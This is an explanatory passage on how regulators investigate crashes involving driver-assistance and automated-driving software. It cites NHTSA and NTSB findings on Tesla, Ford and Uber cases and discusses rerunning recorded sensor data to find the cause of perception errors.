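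The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, gives a similar warning in its case studies. Its *Special Crash Investigations* (2018), on a crash involving a Tesla Model S, states that every crash is a unique sequence of events and doesn't support general conclusions about how the vehicle's safety systems perform.

Collecting more crash records helps only if they include what the software computed. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers the regulator's review of 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the car hit a vehicle, an obstacle or a person in its path. NHTSA had enough data on 109 of these to work out when an attentive driver could have seen the hazard, and in 59 cases this was at least 5 seconds before impact.

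So the driver and the car often both failed to respond adequately to hazards in plain view. But NHTSA sorted the crashes by circumstances and driver attention, not by how the software had labelled the hazard. It refers to the limits of the system's "obstacle detection and/or forward path planning", which covers both cases where the detector missed an object and cases where the planner mishandled a correct detection.

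The track tests raised the question of whether cars misclassify motorcycles, but official investigations provide little evidence on it. None of the six crashes listed in NTSB's *Partial Automation Investigations*, last updated in April 2026, involved a motorcycle.

Investigators often lack the data they need. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in which Ford cars hit stationary vehicles at more than 115 km/h, with no recorded braking by the driver or the system. The NTSB found that critical information about such crashes remains inconsistent and inaccessible to investigators because no federal rule requires cars to record data on partial automation. NHTSA also cautions in its *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* that the crash reports it collects from manufacturers may be incomplete or unverified.

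When the sensor recordings from a crash survive, engineers can alter them and rerun the software to test what caused an error. Uber could have rerun the March 2018 software on the Tempe recording with the bicycle's laser reflections removed. If the label had changed to "pedestrian", the bicycle would have been the likely cause of the error. A second run could have kept the bicycle and added a crosswalk to the software's map. If that had corrected the label, the engineers would still have had to check whether the dependence on crosswalks came from a written rule or from training. Uber's test of the newer software showed that the error could be fixed, but the cause of the error remains unknown without runs like these on the old software.
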